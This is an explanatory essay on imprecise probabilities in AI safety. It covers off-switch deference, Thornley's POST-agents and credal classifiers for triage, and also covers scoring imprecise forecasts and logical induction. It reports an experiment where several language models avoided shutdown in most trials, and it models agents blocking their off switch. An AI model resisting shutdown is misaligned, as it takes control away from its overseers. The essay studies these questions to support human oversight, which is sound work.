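Imprecision about what Alice wants has the opposite effect. Suppose Rob's credal set also includes the original distribution, in which the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60. Under that distribution, deferring is worth 18 − 26e, or 17.48 when e is 0.02. Booking at once is now worth 10 in the worst case, so if Rob uses maximin, he asks Alice first.

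The table shows the lower expectation of each option. In the last row, Rob also considers a distribution in which the hotel is probably bad for Alice.

| What the hotel may be worth to Alice, with e between 0 and 0.02 | Book at once | Ask Alice | Do nothing | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 39.68 | 0 | Book at once |
| −10 to 90, or −40 to 60 | 10 | 17.48 | 0 | Ask Alice |
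| −10 to 90, or −40 to 60, or −90 to 10 | −40 | −0.32 | 0 | Do nothing |

Imprecise credences can therefore lead an agent to book without asking Alice, ask her, or do nothing, depending on what it is uncertain about, so they don't always make it less willing to defer. Doing nothing leaves Alice in control, but an assistant too cautious even to make a suggestion is not much use to her.

The second row also bears on one of Neth's main worries. He argues that if people can mislead the agent, its behaviour depends on its prior beliefs about what they want, which may be as hard to specify correctly as their preferences. In one of his examples, taken from Russell, an agent is confident enough in a climate plan to carry it out without asking, although the plan turns the sky permanently orange. A designer who distrusts the agent's prior could add less favourable distributions to its credal set, and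 an agent using maximin would then take them into account.

A classical agent can do this too. Even if Rob is certain that Alice's error rate is 2%, asking is better than booking once Rob has about a 4% credence in the less favourable −40 to 60 distribution, because asking gains 7.48 if that distribution is right and loses only 0.32 if the other one is. The designer has to think of the less favourable distribution whether or not the agent is classical.

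### Getting the agent to listen

Committing to a plan in advance can stop a maximin agent from avoiding information. Ye argues that more evidence is never worse for an agent that is sure to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. In the coin example, the agent can plan to buy the ticket whatever it learns. This plan has a lower expectation of 1, the same as staying ignorant, so the agent no longer has a reason to pay to avoid the answer. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with credal sets, builds this kind of consistency between plans and later choices into its update rule.

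But an agent that is willing to hear a human's answer may still ignore it. When Alice's buttons may be swapped, the maximin agent has no objection to hearing her, but its best plan is to go ahead whatever she answers.

Another possibility is to replace maximin with a more permissive rule, such as maximality. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits an agent to get free information before a decision, although it sometimes also permits paying to avoid it. They think of the credal set as a committee in which each member has one precise distribution. By Good's theorem, every member would want the information if that member could make the later decision alone. But the committee decides together, and a member may fear that the others will use the information badly. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better than maximality here, and that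 maximality has an advantage over maximin, which sometimes requires the agent to pay to stay ignorant.

An agent with an off switch needs more than permission to ask. In the table's first row, maximality permits Rob either to ask Alice or to book without asking. A designer could add a default that Rob asks unless acting at once is better under every distribution in its credal set. If asking causes no loss and the set includes a distribution under which Alice never makes a mistake, Rob will always ask, because acting at once can't be better than deferring to someone who is always right.

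This default uses imprecision to support human control, and it is easy to state and check. Its drawback is that the agent also obeys people who are probably wrong. In the example where the buttons may be swapped, the agent would let Alice's answer take effect even though the expected result could be as low as −2. It would also give the toddler in the car an off switch unless the designer ruled out the possibility that the child's choices were always right. And Rob stops asking if each question burdens Alice more than the information could help under any distribution.

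The way an agent learns people's preferences also affects whether it defers. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and having them pick the better one, with no option to say that they can't compare the two. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that forcing a choice can make a reasonable person look irrational. Someone who finds two options incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes she has a definite preference will treat one of these choices as an error. In the hotel example, an estimated error rate above 1.2% stopped a confident Rob from deferring.

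Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the agent's model of a person should allow for incomplete preferences. This is a good reason to let people answer "I can't compare these", but not for the agent itself to have imprecise credences. It could have a precise credence that Alice prefers the hotel, another that she prefers to stay at home, and a third that she finds the two incomparable.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

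The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes making agents safe to switch off by changing their preferences while keeping their probabilities precise. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he points to two theorems about agents with complete preferences. Under some plausible conditions, such an agent will almost always prefer either a shorter run or a longer one. Even if it is indifferent, a slight improvement to the longer run will give it a reason to resist shutdown.

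Thornley's solution is to train the agent to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, from when it starts until someone shuts it down. A POST-agent has no preference between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

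He proves that, under some further conditions, a POST-agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probabilities of different run lengths. Suppose an agent earns money for its user, who may shut it down after one hour or after ten. It would earn 5 in one hour or 50 in ten. It could pay 1 to block the off switch, which would raise the probability of a ten-hour run from 0.5 to 0.99.

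| | One-hour run | Ten-hour run | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| Block the switch | 4 | 49 | 48.55 |

An ordinary agent blocks the switch because a ten-hour run earns much more than a shorter one. A POST-agent compares the options separately for each run length. At both lengths, it earns 1 less if it blocks the switch, so it doesn't block it.

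Maximality also gives an agent incomplete preferences, but these don't make it safe to switch off. Suppose the expected value of continuing to run ranges from −10 to 30 across an agent's credal set, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent has no preference between running and shutting down. If its task becomes more valuable and the range rises to between 10 and 50, it prefers to keep running. More evidence could have the same effect by narrowing the range to values above 0. The POST-agent's lack of preference doesn't come from uncertainty, so neither a more valuable task nor more evidence will remove it.

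As with credal sets, one objection is that other agents could exploit incomplete preferences through a series of trades. Thornley answers that a POST-agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. He also argues that POST should be easier to train than a general respect for human wishes, because it is much simpler. The training method reduces an agent's reward if it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it learns to choose the length at random.

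*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a test of this method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. Their agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game longer. After training, the agents chose the game's length almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible for that length.

Thorstad objects that this measure of success hides a serious drawback. In one example, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it to reach more coins. A POST-agent sometimes chooses the short game, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins. The drawback is real, but it comes from the same indifference that makes the agent safe, since an agent that will give something up to get a longer game may also give something up to block an off switch. The designer could leave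 decisions about longer runs to people, though this would be awkward for a robot that has to recharge itself.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance. These models are now old, and the tasks involved no serious harm, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do when much more was at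 stake.

Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people would often comply without any special training. The Off-Switch Game rests on the same reasoning, which gives an agent less reason to comply when it thinks the person is mistaken. A POST-agent has no incentive to give anything up to block the switch, even if it is certain that the person is pressing it by mistake. But POST does not give an agent a reason to ask before it acts. If booking the hotel has no effect on how long Rob runs, a POST-agent with Rob's beliefs could leave its off switch alone and still book the room without consulting Alice.

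## Machine-learning systems that report ranges of probabilities

A person deciding whether to overrule an AI system needs to know how much evidence its judgment is based on. An ordinary classifier, which sorts inputs such as medical images into classes, outputs one probability for each class. It can assign a 90% probability of being healthy both to a scan that resembles thousands of training examples and to a scan unlike any of them. A credal classifier outputs a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, often expressed as a range of probabilities for each class. Its designers hope that the range will be wider when there is little evidence.

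### Where the ranges come from

Most credal classifiers get their ranges from several models that fit the same data. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, compare three main ways of doing this with a new method of their own:

- Designers can train ten networks from different random starting points. The range for a class runs from the lowest probability that any network gives it to the highest.
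- They can train ten Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over their internal settings, and start each from a different prior. The credal set contains the ten predictions and all their weighted averages.
- They can keep every model that makes the training data at least α times as probable as the best model does, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

The last method is easiest to see with a single unknown probability. Suppose cars have crossed a stretch of road eight times without a crash. If the probability of a crash on each crossing is p, the probability of this record is (1 − p)⁸. The best-fitting value of p is 0, which gives the record a probability of 1. If α is 0.15, the range includes every p that gives the record a probability of at least 0.15, which means every p up to about 0.21. The upper limit would be 0.85 after one safe crossing and about 0.09 after twenty.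 Designers can't search through all possible neural networks in this way, so they approximate the range with an ensemble or by adjusting the outputs of one network.

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, get their ranges from the votes of the people who label the training data. If seven of ten people call a picture a cat, the label allows every distribution that gives "cat" at least 0.7. The network has two output layers. One learns to do well under the least favourable distribution the label allows, the other under the most favourable, and the range runs between their outputs. Wang and Chau report that the method balances accuracy, calibration and abstention well. But the label depends only on the share of votes, so 700 votes out of 1,000 allow the same distributions as seven out of ten.

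### From a patient to a decision

Löhr and colleagues' own method, CreWare, needs only one network. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, then remove its last layer. The rest of the network turns each input into a list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar lists. Store the lists for the training examples.
2. Compare a new input with the 200 nearest stored examples, and give each a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close it is.
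3. Add up the weights for each class. A class's share of the total is its estimated probability.
4. Treat the weights as if they were counts of observations, and keep every probability that fits them at least α times as well as the estimate does.

Suppose a hospital uses this method to decide whether to send patients home or to intensive care. The costs come from Löhr and colleagues' simulated triage problem, leaving out patients with flu. Sending a patient home costs 20 if the patient has sepsis and nothing if they are healthy. Intensive care costs 2 for a patient with sepsis and 8 for a healthy one. For each of three patients, a tenth of the weight belongs to training examples with sepsis, but the total weight differs. With α = 0.95, the results are:

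| Total weight | Range for sepsis | Worst expected cost, home | Worst expected cost, intensive care | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 2.7 | 7.6 | Home |
| 1 | 0.03 to 0.22 | 4.4 | 7.8 | Home |
| 0.1 | 0.00 to 0.58 | 11.6 | 8.0 | Intensive care |

An agent that used only the estimate of 0.10 would send all three patients home. The range lets the hospital treat the third patient differently, because the training data include almost no one like that patient.

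The full decision rule is more cautious than maximin alone. It is designed to reduce the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 5%, so it ignores losses below a threshold that the designers set using held-out data. When the system must output one distribution instead of an action, the rule distorts the probabilities by design. In one of Löhr and colleagues' examples, the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, but the rule outputs 0.61 and 0.39 to limit the penalty if the unlikely class is correct. A doctor who read 0.39 as the system's credence would be misled, so the designers should display the range as well.

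### Unfamiliar images and dangerous roads

Löhr and colleagues tested whether the credal sets grow when a classifier is given a kind of image it was not trained on. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, and another on images of blood cells. The scores below give the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a wider spread of predictions than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

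| Method | Photographs vs other photographs (CIFAR-100) | Photographs vs house numbers | Blood cells vs other tissue (PathMNIST) | Blood cells vs breast scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, lowest to highest | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.773 | 0.025 |
| Ten priors | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.744 | 0.001 |
| Ten networks close to the best fit | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.573 | 0.043 |
| CreWare | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.906 | 0.983 |

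On photographs, CreWare was only slightly better than the ensembles. The breast scans show a serious weakness in ranges based on disagreement between models. The ten networks had never seen a breast scan, yet they nearly always disagreed less about one than about a blood cell. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, which makes the range narrow and wrong.

In another test, the classifier labeled tissue images that the researchers had corrupted at five levels of severity. CreWare with the cautious rule matched or beat two methods that train a single network to avoid large losses, as well as an ensemble that used the same rule. On average, it performed slightly worse on mildly corrupted images, but it did better than the others on badly corrupted ones.

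The clearest demonstration is a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three dangerous cells, each with a crash probability of 0.1, so about 27% of drives end in a crash. The short route has an expected reward of 20.4, and a long detour has a guaranteed reward of 14. The agents know about each dangerous cell only from 1 to 50 earlier observations. An agent that maximized expected reward using the best-fitting crash probabilities crashed in 27% of its drives. A second agent used the same estimates but tried to avoid the worst outcomes. It still took the short route when the data contained no crash, because its estimated crash probability was then 0. The agent with credal sets never crashed, but it received the lower reward.

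### Could ordinary probabilities do the same job?

The driving result is stronger evidence against best-fitting estimates than for ranges. No sensible classical agent would become certain that a road was safe after a few crossings. An agent that began by treating every crash probability as equally likely would, after eight safe crossings, estimate the probability at 1/10, which happens to be the true value. With the same aversion to the worst outcomes, it would also take the detour. Löhr and colleagues cite earlier work by Marc Rigter and others that combines such aversion with a second-order distribution over the unknown probabilities, but don't include it among their baselines.

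A classical agent could also build a second-order distribution from CreWare's stored weights with almost the same amount of computation. Suppose it starts by treating every probability of sepsis as equally likely and counts the weights as observations. Its credence in sepsis is then (weight for sepsis + 1)/(total weight + 2), which is 0.17, 0.37 and 0.48 for the three patients. It sends the first home and the other two to intensive care. If it had started by expecting 10% of such patients to have sepsis, its credence would have stayed at 0.10 and it would have sent all three home. So a classical agent can be just as cautious as the credal agent, but its caution depends on its prior, much as the credal agent's depends on α.

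For the ensembles, an even simpler comparison is the average of the ten networks' predictions, a single distribution that requires the same training as the range. Designers can then calibrate this distribution, adjusting it so that, for example, 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. But calibration on familiar data may fail on unfamiliar data, where CreWare did best. Its advantage there may come from comparing each input with the training examples, which a classical system can also do. Giving CreWare and a classical system the same stored examples would show whether the ranges themselves help.

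CreWare needs little computation for a credal classifier. Training it took about a tenth as long as training the ensembles and less than a twentieth as long as training the ten Bayesian networks. Ranges take more computation when a system reasons through many uncertain steps. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The probability that both succeed is between 0.36 and 0.81. The paper's exact method repeats the calculation for every combination of extreme values, or 2ᵏ times for k unknown probabilities. For 20 unknown probabilities, that is about a million times. A faster method needs only one pass, but its ranges may be wider than necessary.

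### How wide should a range be?

A range of probabilities should be wide enough to reflect the system's ignorance but narrow enough to be useful. Checking the width directly requires knowing the true probabilities, which is rarely possible. Löhr and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 in which many people had labelled each picture, and treated the proportion of people who chose each label as its true probability. They measured how often the credal set contained these proportions and how narrow it was. CreWare did well on both measures. Most data sets can't be used for this test because they have only one label for each example.

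The choice of α strongly affects the width of the ranges. Under a large-sample approximation for a single unknown probability, α = 0.15 gives roughly a 95% confidence interval and α = 0.95 gives about a 25% one. Löhr and colleagues used 0.15 for the driving task and 0.95 to detect unfamiliar images. The narrower ranges were good at showing which images were less familiar, but a doctor should not assume that such a range probably contains the true probability. With α = 0.15, the range for the second patient in the sepsis example would be 0.00 to 0.91, and maximin would choose intensive care.

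In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) proposes a score for comparing classifiers that adds the distance between the credal set and the truth to a penalty for the size of the set. The score makes the trade-off between the two explicit, but the designer still has to choose how heavily to weigh size. With no penalty, a classifier that always reported every possible distribution would get a perfect score, and a large enough penalty would favour single distributions.

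### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

Rewarding a forecaster for honesty is much easier when its credence is a single number. The Brier score, the squared penalty from the accuracy argument, is strictly proper, so the forecaster minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting its true credence.

Now suppose that the forecaster's credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, that it must report one number, and that it minimizes its worst expected penalty. If it reports r and the true probability is p, its expected penalty is r² + p(1 − 2r). If it reports 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 whatever p is. The worst expected penalty is higher for any other report, with the worst case at p = 0.7 for lower reports and p = 0.2 for higher ones. The forecaster therefore reports 0.5. A forecaster with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 or a precise credence of 0.5 would also report 0.5, so an overseer who sees only the report can't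 tell these forecasters apart.

An obvious remedy is to ask for both ends of the range and score those. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, announced the impossibility result mentioned in the first section, that no such score is strictly proper if it is a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, prove a slightly more general version. They show that the following assumptions contradict one another:

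- The forecaster's belief can be any range between 0 and 1.
- The penalty is a single number.
- It depends only on the reported range and on whether the claim is true.
- A small change in the range makes only a small change in the penalty.
- If the forecaster considers one report rational, it also considers rational any report that does at least as well whether or not the claim is true.
- The forecaster considers only its own range rational to report.

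The range 0.1 to 0.5 can be changed gradually into 0.4 to 0.8 by two routes: raising the upper end first, which passes through 0.1 to 0.8, or raising the lower end first, which passes through 0.4 to 0.5. On both routes, the penalty for a true claim takes every value between its starting and final values, so some range on one route has the same penalty for a true claim as a different range on the other. Whichever of these two ranges has the lower penalty for a false claim does at least as well whether the claim is true or false. A forecaster who holds the other range therefore cannot consider its own report the only rational one.

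### Ways round the result

Allowing sudden jumps in the penalty doesn't help much. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the penalty would have to jump almost everywhere, so tiny changes in a report could greatly change its score. They prefer to drop the last assumption and let a forecaster consider several reports equally good. But they also prove that, under a few further plausible conditions, every such score treats a range as a single number inside it, such as its midpoint. The range 0 to 1 might then always get the same score as a precise credence of 0.5. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think the case for ranges depends on the quality of the evidence, not on accuracy. But such a score gives the forecaster no reason to reveal its ignorance to an overseer.

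The philosopher Jim Joyce rejects the assumption that a single number can measure the accuracy of a range. One could instead give a range a set of penalties, one for each credence in it. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, describe an odd consequence of a natural way to compare such sets. Delia has credence 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets, which fits her evidence, but she would enjoy believing in it. Accuracy gives her no reason not to switch to the range 0 to 1, and then no reason not to settle on 0.9, even though she has learned nothing new.

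Builes and colleagues therefore judge credences by the guesses they support when someone has to choose between two claims. On their account, a person has a reason not to swap a precise credence for a range, but accuracy gives them no reason not to swap a range for any precise credence in it. This stops Delia at the first step, but doesn't stop an AI system that knows almost nothing from giving its user an exact figure.

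*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes a way to reward honest ranges by involving the person who uses the forecast. In a simple version, the user receives the range, then draws a random weight w between 0 and 1 and acts on the probability (1 − w) × lower end + w × upper end. The forecaster gets a share of the user's gain or loss, which the Brier score can stand in for here.

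The forecaster evaluates its own prospects with the same weight, w. If its range is 0.2 to 0.7, its prospects are best if the user acts on 0.25 when w is 0.1 and on 0.65 when w is 0.9. Only an honest report leads the user to do both. The weight has to be random, because a forecaster who knew that w would be 0.5 could report 0 to 0.9, or just 0.45, with the same result. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, since the penalty now also depends on the random draw.

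The scheme relies on the forecaster adopting the user's weight as its own. A forecaster that minimizes its worst expected penalty would instead report 0.5 for both ends, which guarantees an expected penalty of 0.25 whatever w is. Singh and colleagues leave applications in machine learning to future work. Ordinary training would cause a similar problem because it lowers the average penalty over many examples. If 45% of the claims that look alike to a network are true, the average Brier penalty is lowest when both ends of the range are 0.45. Training with the reward that makes Singh and colleagues' forecaster honest would therefore lead this network to report a single number.

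### Training an AI to say how uncertain it is

Suppose an AI assistant tells a user that a medicine has a 45% chance of helping. The user can't tell whether this figure is based on large trials or on almost no evidence. If the assistant instead gives a range of 20% to 70%, the user can see that better evidence could change the advice, and may decide to see a specialist first. This helps human oversight, provided that the range reflects the evidence the system has.

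Outcomes are a poor check on whether a reported range of probabilities was right. If a system reports a probability of 0.2 to 0.7 that a medicine will help, the medicine either helps or doesn't, and neither result shows whether the range was right. An overseer can collect many claims that were given this range and count how many were true. If 90% were, the range was wrong. But a system that reported 0 to 1 for everything would never fail this test, and any system could widen its ranges to avoid failing. A single probability is easier to check, because the overseer can reward it using a proper scoring rule and test its calibration.

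Designers can avoid the problem of incentives by calculating the range from a fixed formula, as CreWare does, instead of training the system to choose it. An overseer can then inspect the stored examples behind a wide range. The formula still depends on how the network represents its inputs, which Löhr and colleagues say needs closer study. The formula is also harder to apply to a language model's statements. Manchingal adapted a method based on sets of classes to the language model Llama 2, using sets of candidates to represent uncertainty about the next piece of text. But uncertainty about the next word is different from uncertainty about whether a claim is true. For example, a model may be unsure whether to write "probably" or "likely" even when it has no doubt about the facts.

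A classical assistant could show that its evidence is thin by making a second forecast. Along with its credence of 0.45, it could say how likely that credence is to rise above 0.7 or fall below 0.2 after it reads the results of another trial. As with the two coins in the first section, the less it knows, the more it should expect its credence to change. The overseer can then give it the results and use the Brier score to check the forecast against its new credence. The assistant could cheat by choosing a new credence that matches the forecast, so the overseer should also score that credence against what happens to patients. This takes more work than reading a range, and the overseer must be able to obtain new evidence.

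## Uncertainty about unproved mathematics

An AI agent can be uncertain about something even when it has all the information needed to work it out. For example, the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic are enough to determine whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. But classical probability doesn't allow an agent that hasn't yet computed the digit to assign a credence of 0.1 to its being a 7.

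If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and so also from "1 + 1 = 2" together with those axioms. A claim cannot be more probable than its consequences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that the agent must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

The agent could avoid the problem for this digit by computing it, but no program can do the same for all of arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) that no computable assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic both obeys the axioms of probability and gives every theorem probability 1.

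Their proof assumes that such an assignment exists and uses it to construct a program that goes through the sentences one at a time. For each sentence, the program accepts either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one always does, and the program can find it by calculating both probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly above 0. The program would settle every sentence of arithmetic without contradiction, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

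Any program with credences about arithmetic in general therefore breaks the classical rules of probability somewhere. A designer can choose not to use credal sets or quantum probability, but can't avoid these violations and can only choose how they occur.

I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem about free information, recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. One idea from this literature lets an agent ignore an implication until the agent has proved it. An agent that has not computed the digit may then have a credence of 0.1, or equally one of 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this approach leaves open what the credence should be before the proof.

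Ordinary statistics can supply credences for a narrow class of mathematical questions. For example, a classical agent can treat the digits of pi as rolls of a ten-sided die with an unknown bias. The first 1,000 decimal digits include 95 sevens, so if the agent began by treating every bias as equally likely, its credence that an uncomputed digit is a 7 is now (95 + 1)/(1,000 + 10), or about 0.095. This is good enough for many purposes, but the die model leaves out arithmetic, so it couldn't use a proof that two distant digits were equal. The agent would also need a separate model for each kind of mathematical question and some way to keep the models consistent.

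### Sentences as shares

Logical induction, the theory that Garrabrant and colleagues developed, is a single method for all mathematical sentences. It treats a credence as a price. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and an agent with credence 0.1 buys and sells shares at 0.10. The agent publishes new prices every "day", which is just one step of its calculation. The theory has three other ingredients:

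- A deductive process releases a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might release every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, likens this process to a theorem prover.
- A trader is a program that looks at all the prices so far and places orders. It must be efficient, which means that its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n³.
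- A plausible world is a way of labelling every sentence true or false that fits the theorems released so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not".

A trader's cash and shares have a total value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the agent if, over all days and plausible worlds, this value never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. An agent meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

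Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process releases a proof on day 10. Before then, the trader spends 4.50 on nine shares, which is the most it could ever lose. From day 10 on, every share it buys for 0.50 is worth 1 in every plausible world, so its profit grows without limit and the agent fails the criterion. If the agent instead raises its price to 1 on day 50, the trader's profit stops at 24.50. The criterion permits the agent's loss because it is finite.

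A trader can also make money on sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the deductive process proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten shares in A at 0.20 and ten in B at 0.30 pays 5 for holdings worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

The criterion weakens the ban on Dutch books, which no limited reasoner can fully obey. A reasoner violates the criterion only if an efficient program could make unlimited profit at limited risk by betting against the reasoner.

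### Finding prices that no trader can beat

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and the agent must resist them all. *Logical Induction* describes an algorithm that does this in four steps:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. A program that fails to produce a valid order in time makes no trade that day. The trader in position k on the list joins the market on day k.
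2. Cap their budgets. The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. It scales down any order that could cost a copy more than it has left in some plausible world.
3. Add up the orders. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so traders further down the list count for less.
4. Find prices at which the combined order can gain at most 1/2ⁿ on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

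In the last step, the orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on the orders. The algorithm can resolve this circularity because orders must change continuously as prices change. Consider an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined order would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't make money. The algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices that are close enough.

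In a market with one sentence and the first two traders on the list, trader 1 might order 0.8 − p shares at price p and trader 2 might order 0.2 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The copies of trader 1 have a total weight of 1/2, and those of trader 2 have a total weight of 1/4. The combined order is 0.45 − 0.75p, which is zero when p is 0.60. At that price, the copies of trader 1 buy a total of 0.1 shares and the copies of trader 2 sell 0.1. If a proof of the sentence arrives later, trader 1 will have more money to bet with and trader 2 will have less, so trader 1 can have more influence on future prices.

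These prices keep the combined order's total gain below 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. The budgets and weights limit the copies' combined losses to 2. If any trader could make unlimited profit at limited risk, its share of the combined order would eventually gain more than the other copies could lose, and the total would exceed 1. The prices prevent this, so no efficient trader exploits the agent.

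### A digit far beyond reach

*Logical Induction* uses the Ackermann function to pick digits of pi that are too far along for the agent to compute. The function grows so fast that its values soon become too large to write out in full. The nth claim is that the nth of these digits is a 7. A program can write the claim down quickly but would need far longer to check it.

Suppose the agent priced each new claim at 0.07. A trader could buy a share, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then buy a share in the newest claim, so it would never risk more than a small amount at a time. After 1,000 shares it would have paid 70 and received about 100, and its profit would keep growing. If the price were 0.13, the trader could profit by selling. To meet the criterion, the price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach 0.10.

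The same goes for the other nine digits. The ten prices for a position must also approach a total of 1, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying or selling all ten shares. Once the deductive process computes the digit, the price of that digit's share goes to 1 and the other nine prices go to 0.

This result assumes that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the agent's own prices, can pick out claims about pi's digits that are true at a rate other than one in ten. If sevens were more common at every other position, a trader would profit from the pattern until the prices reflected it. The result doesn't constrain early prices, so the price of the fifth claim on day 5 could be anything.

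### What a logical inductor is sure to learn

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of properties from the criterion. These matter most for an AI agent:

- Coherence in the limit. The price of every sentence settles down, and the final prices obey classical probability. Theorems end at 1 and contradictions at 0, while a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends somewhere in between.
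- Timely learning. If an efficient program can write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof is.
- Self-trust. Roughly, if the agent supposes that its future credence in a sentence will be above 0.95, its present credence on that supposition is at least 0.95.

Coherence in the limit is the easiest of these to come close to. A program could assign every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and it would eventually be right about every theorem. Timely learning is much harder. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general. A logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the next output being 0, 1 or 2 long before anyone could finish running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's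 unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

A logical inductor can learn only so much from examples. It becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction in arithmetic is shorter than a million symbols, or than any other length that a program can calculate. But its credence that arithmetic has no contradiction at all stays below 1. No computable method can become fully coherent in the limit and also become certain of every general claim whose instances are all true. Mercier and colleagues show that, for an agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic, doing both would turn its probabilities into a complete list of arithmetical truths, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can define.

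### No deadline for being right

All these guarantees are about the long run. A designer could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the agent would still meet the criterion. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay above 0.99 or any other level below 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do.

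Mercier and colleagues criticize any method that finds a probability only in the limit, because the user doesn't know at any finite stage how far the current value is from the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but they usually know how quickly their estimates improve. The criticism applies to a logical inductor's final prices. Timely learning is only a partial answer, because nobody knows in advance when the agent will have learned a given pattern.

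Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and call their algorithm impractical. It is valuable as a proof that one program can, in principle, learn to reason well about all of mathematics. Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly, has a similar role for empirical questions.

### Temporary incoherence

The algorithm's prices break the probability axioms every day. Each day it gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences, so some sentences and their negations both have a price of 0. Sentences that the traders bet on can also have incoherent prices, such as 0.55 for A and 0.50 for not-A.

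A logical inductor moves away from incoherent prices, because an efficient trader that could keep finding them would make unlimited profit. Its final credences form an ordinary classical distribution. In contrast, an agent with quantum beliefs would still give order-dependent answers after unlimited thought, and one with a credal set may keep a wide range forever if no evidence arrives. A logical inductor's credences depart from classical probability because its reasoning is unfinished. But a real agent's reasoning is always unfinished, so its designer has to plan for incoherent credences for as long as the agent runs.

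Other parties can exploit those credences. Suppose an agent sells tickets for 0.10 that each pay 1 if a distant digit of pi has a given value, and the buyer has already computed the digits. The buyer takes only winning tickets, and the agent loses 0.90 on each one. The criterion doesn't prevent this, because the buyer has done more computing than the traders that the agent guards against. Any program with limited computing power is vulnerable in the same way. A sensible designer would limit how much the agent can bet on mathematical claims, especially against someone who may have a faster computer.

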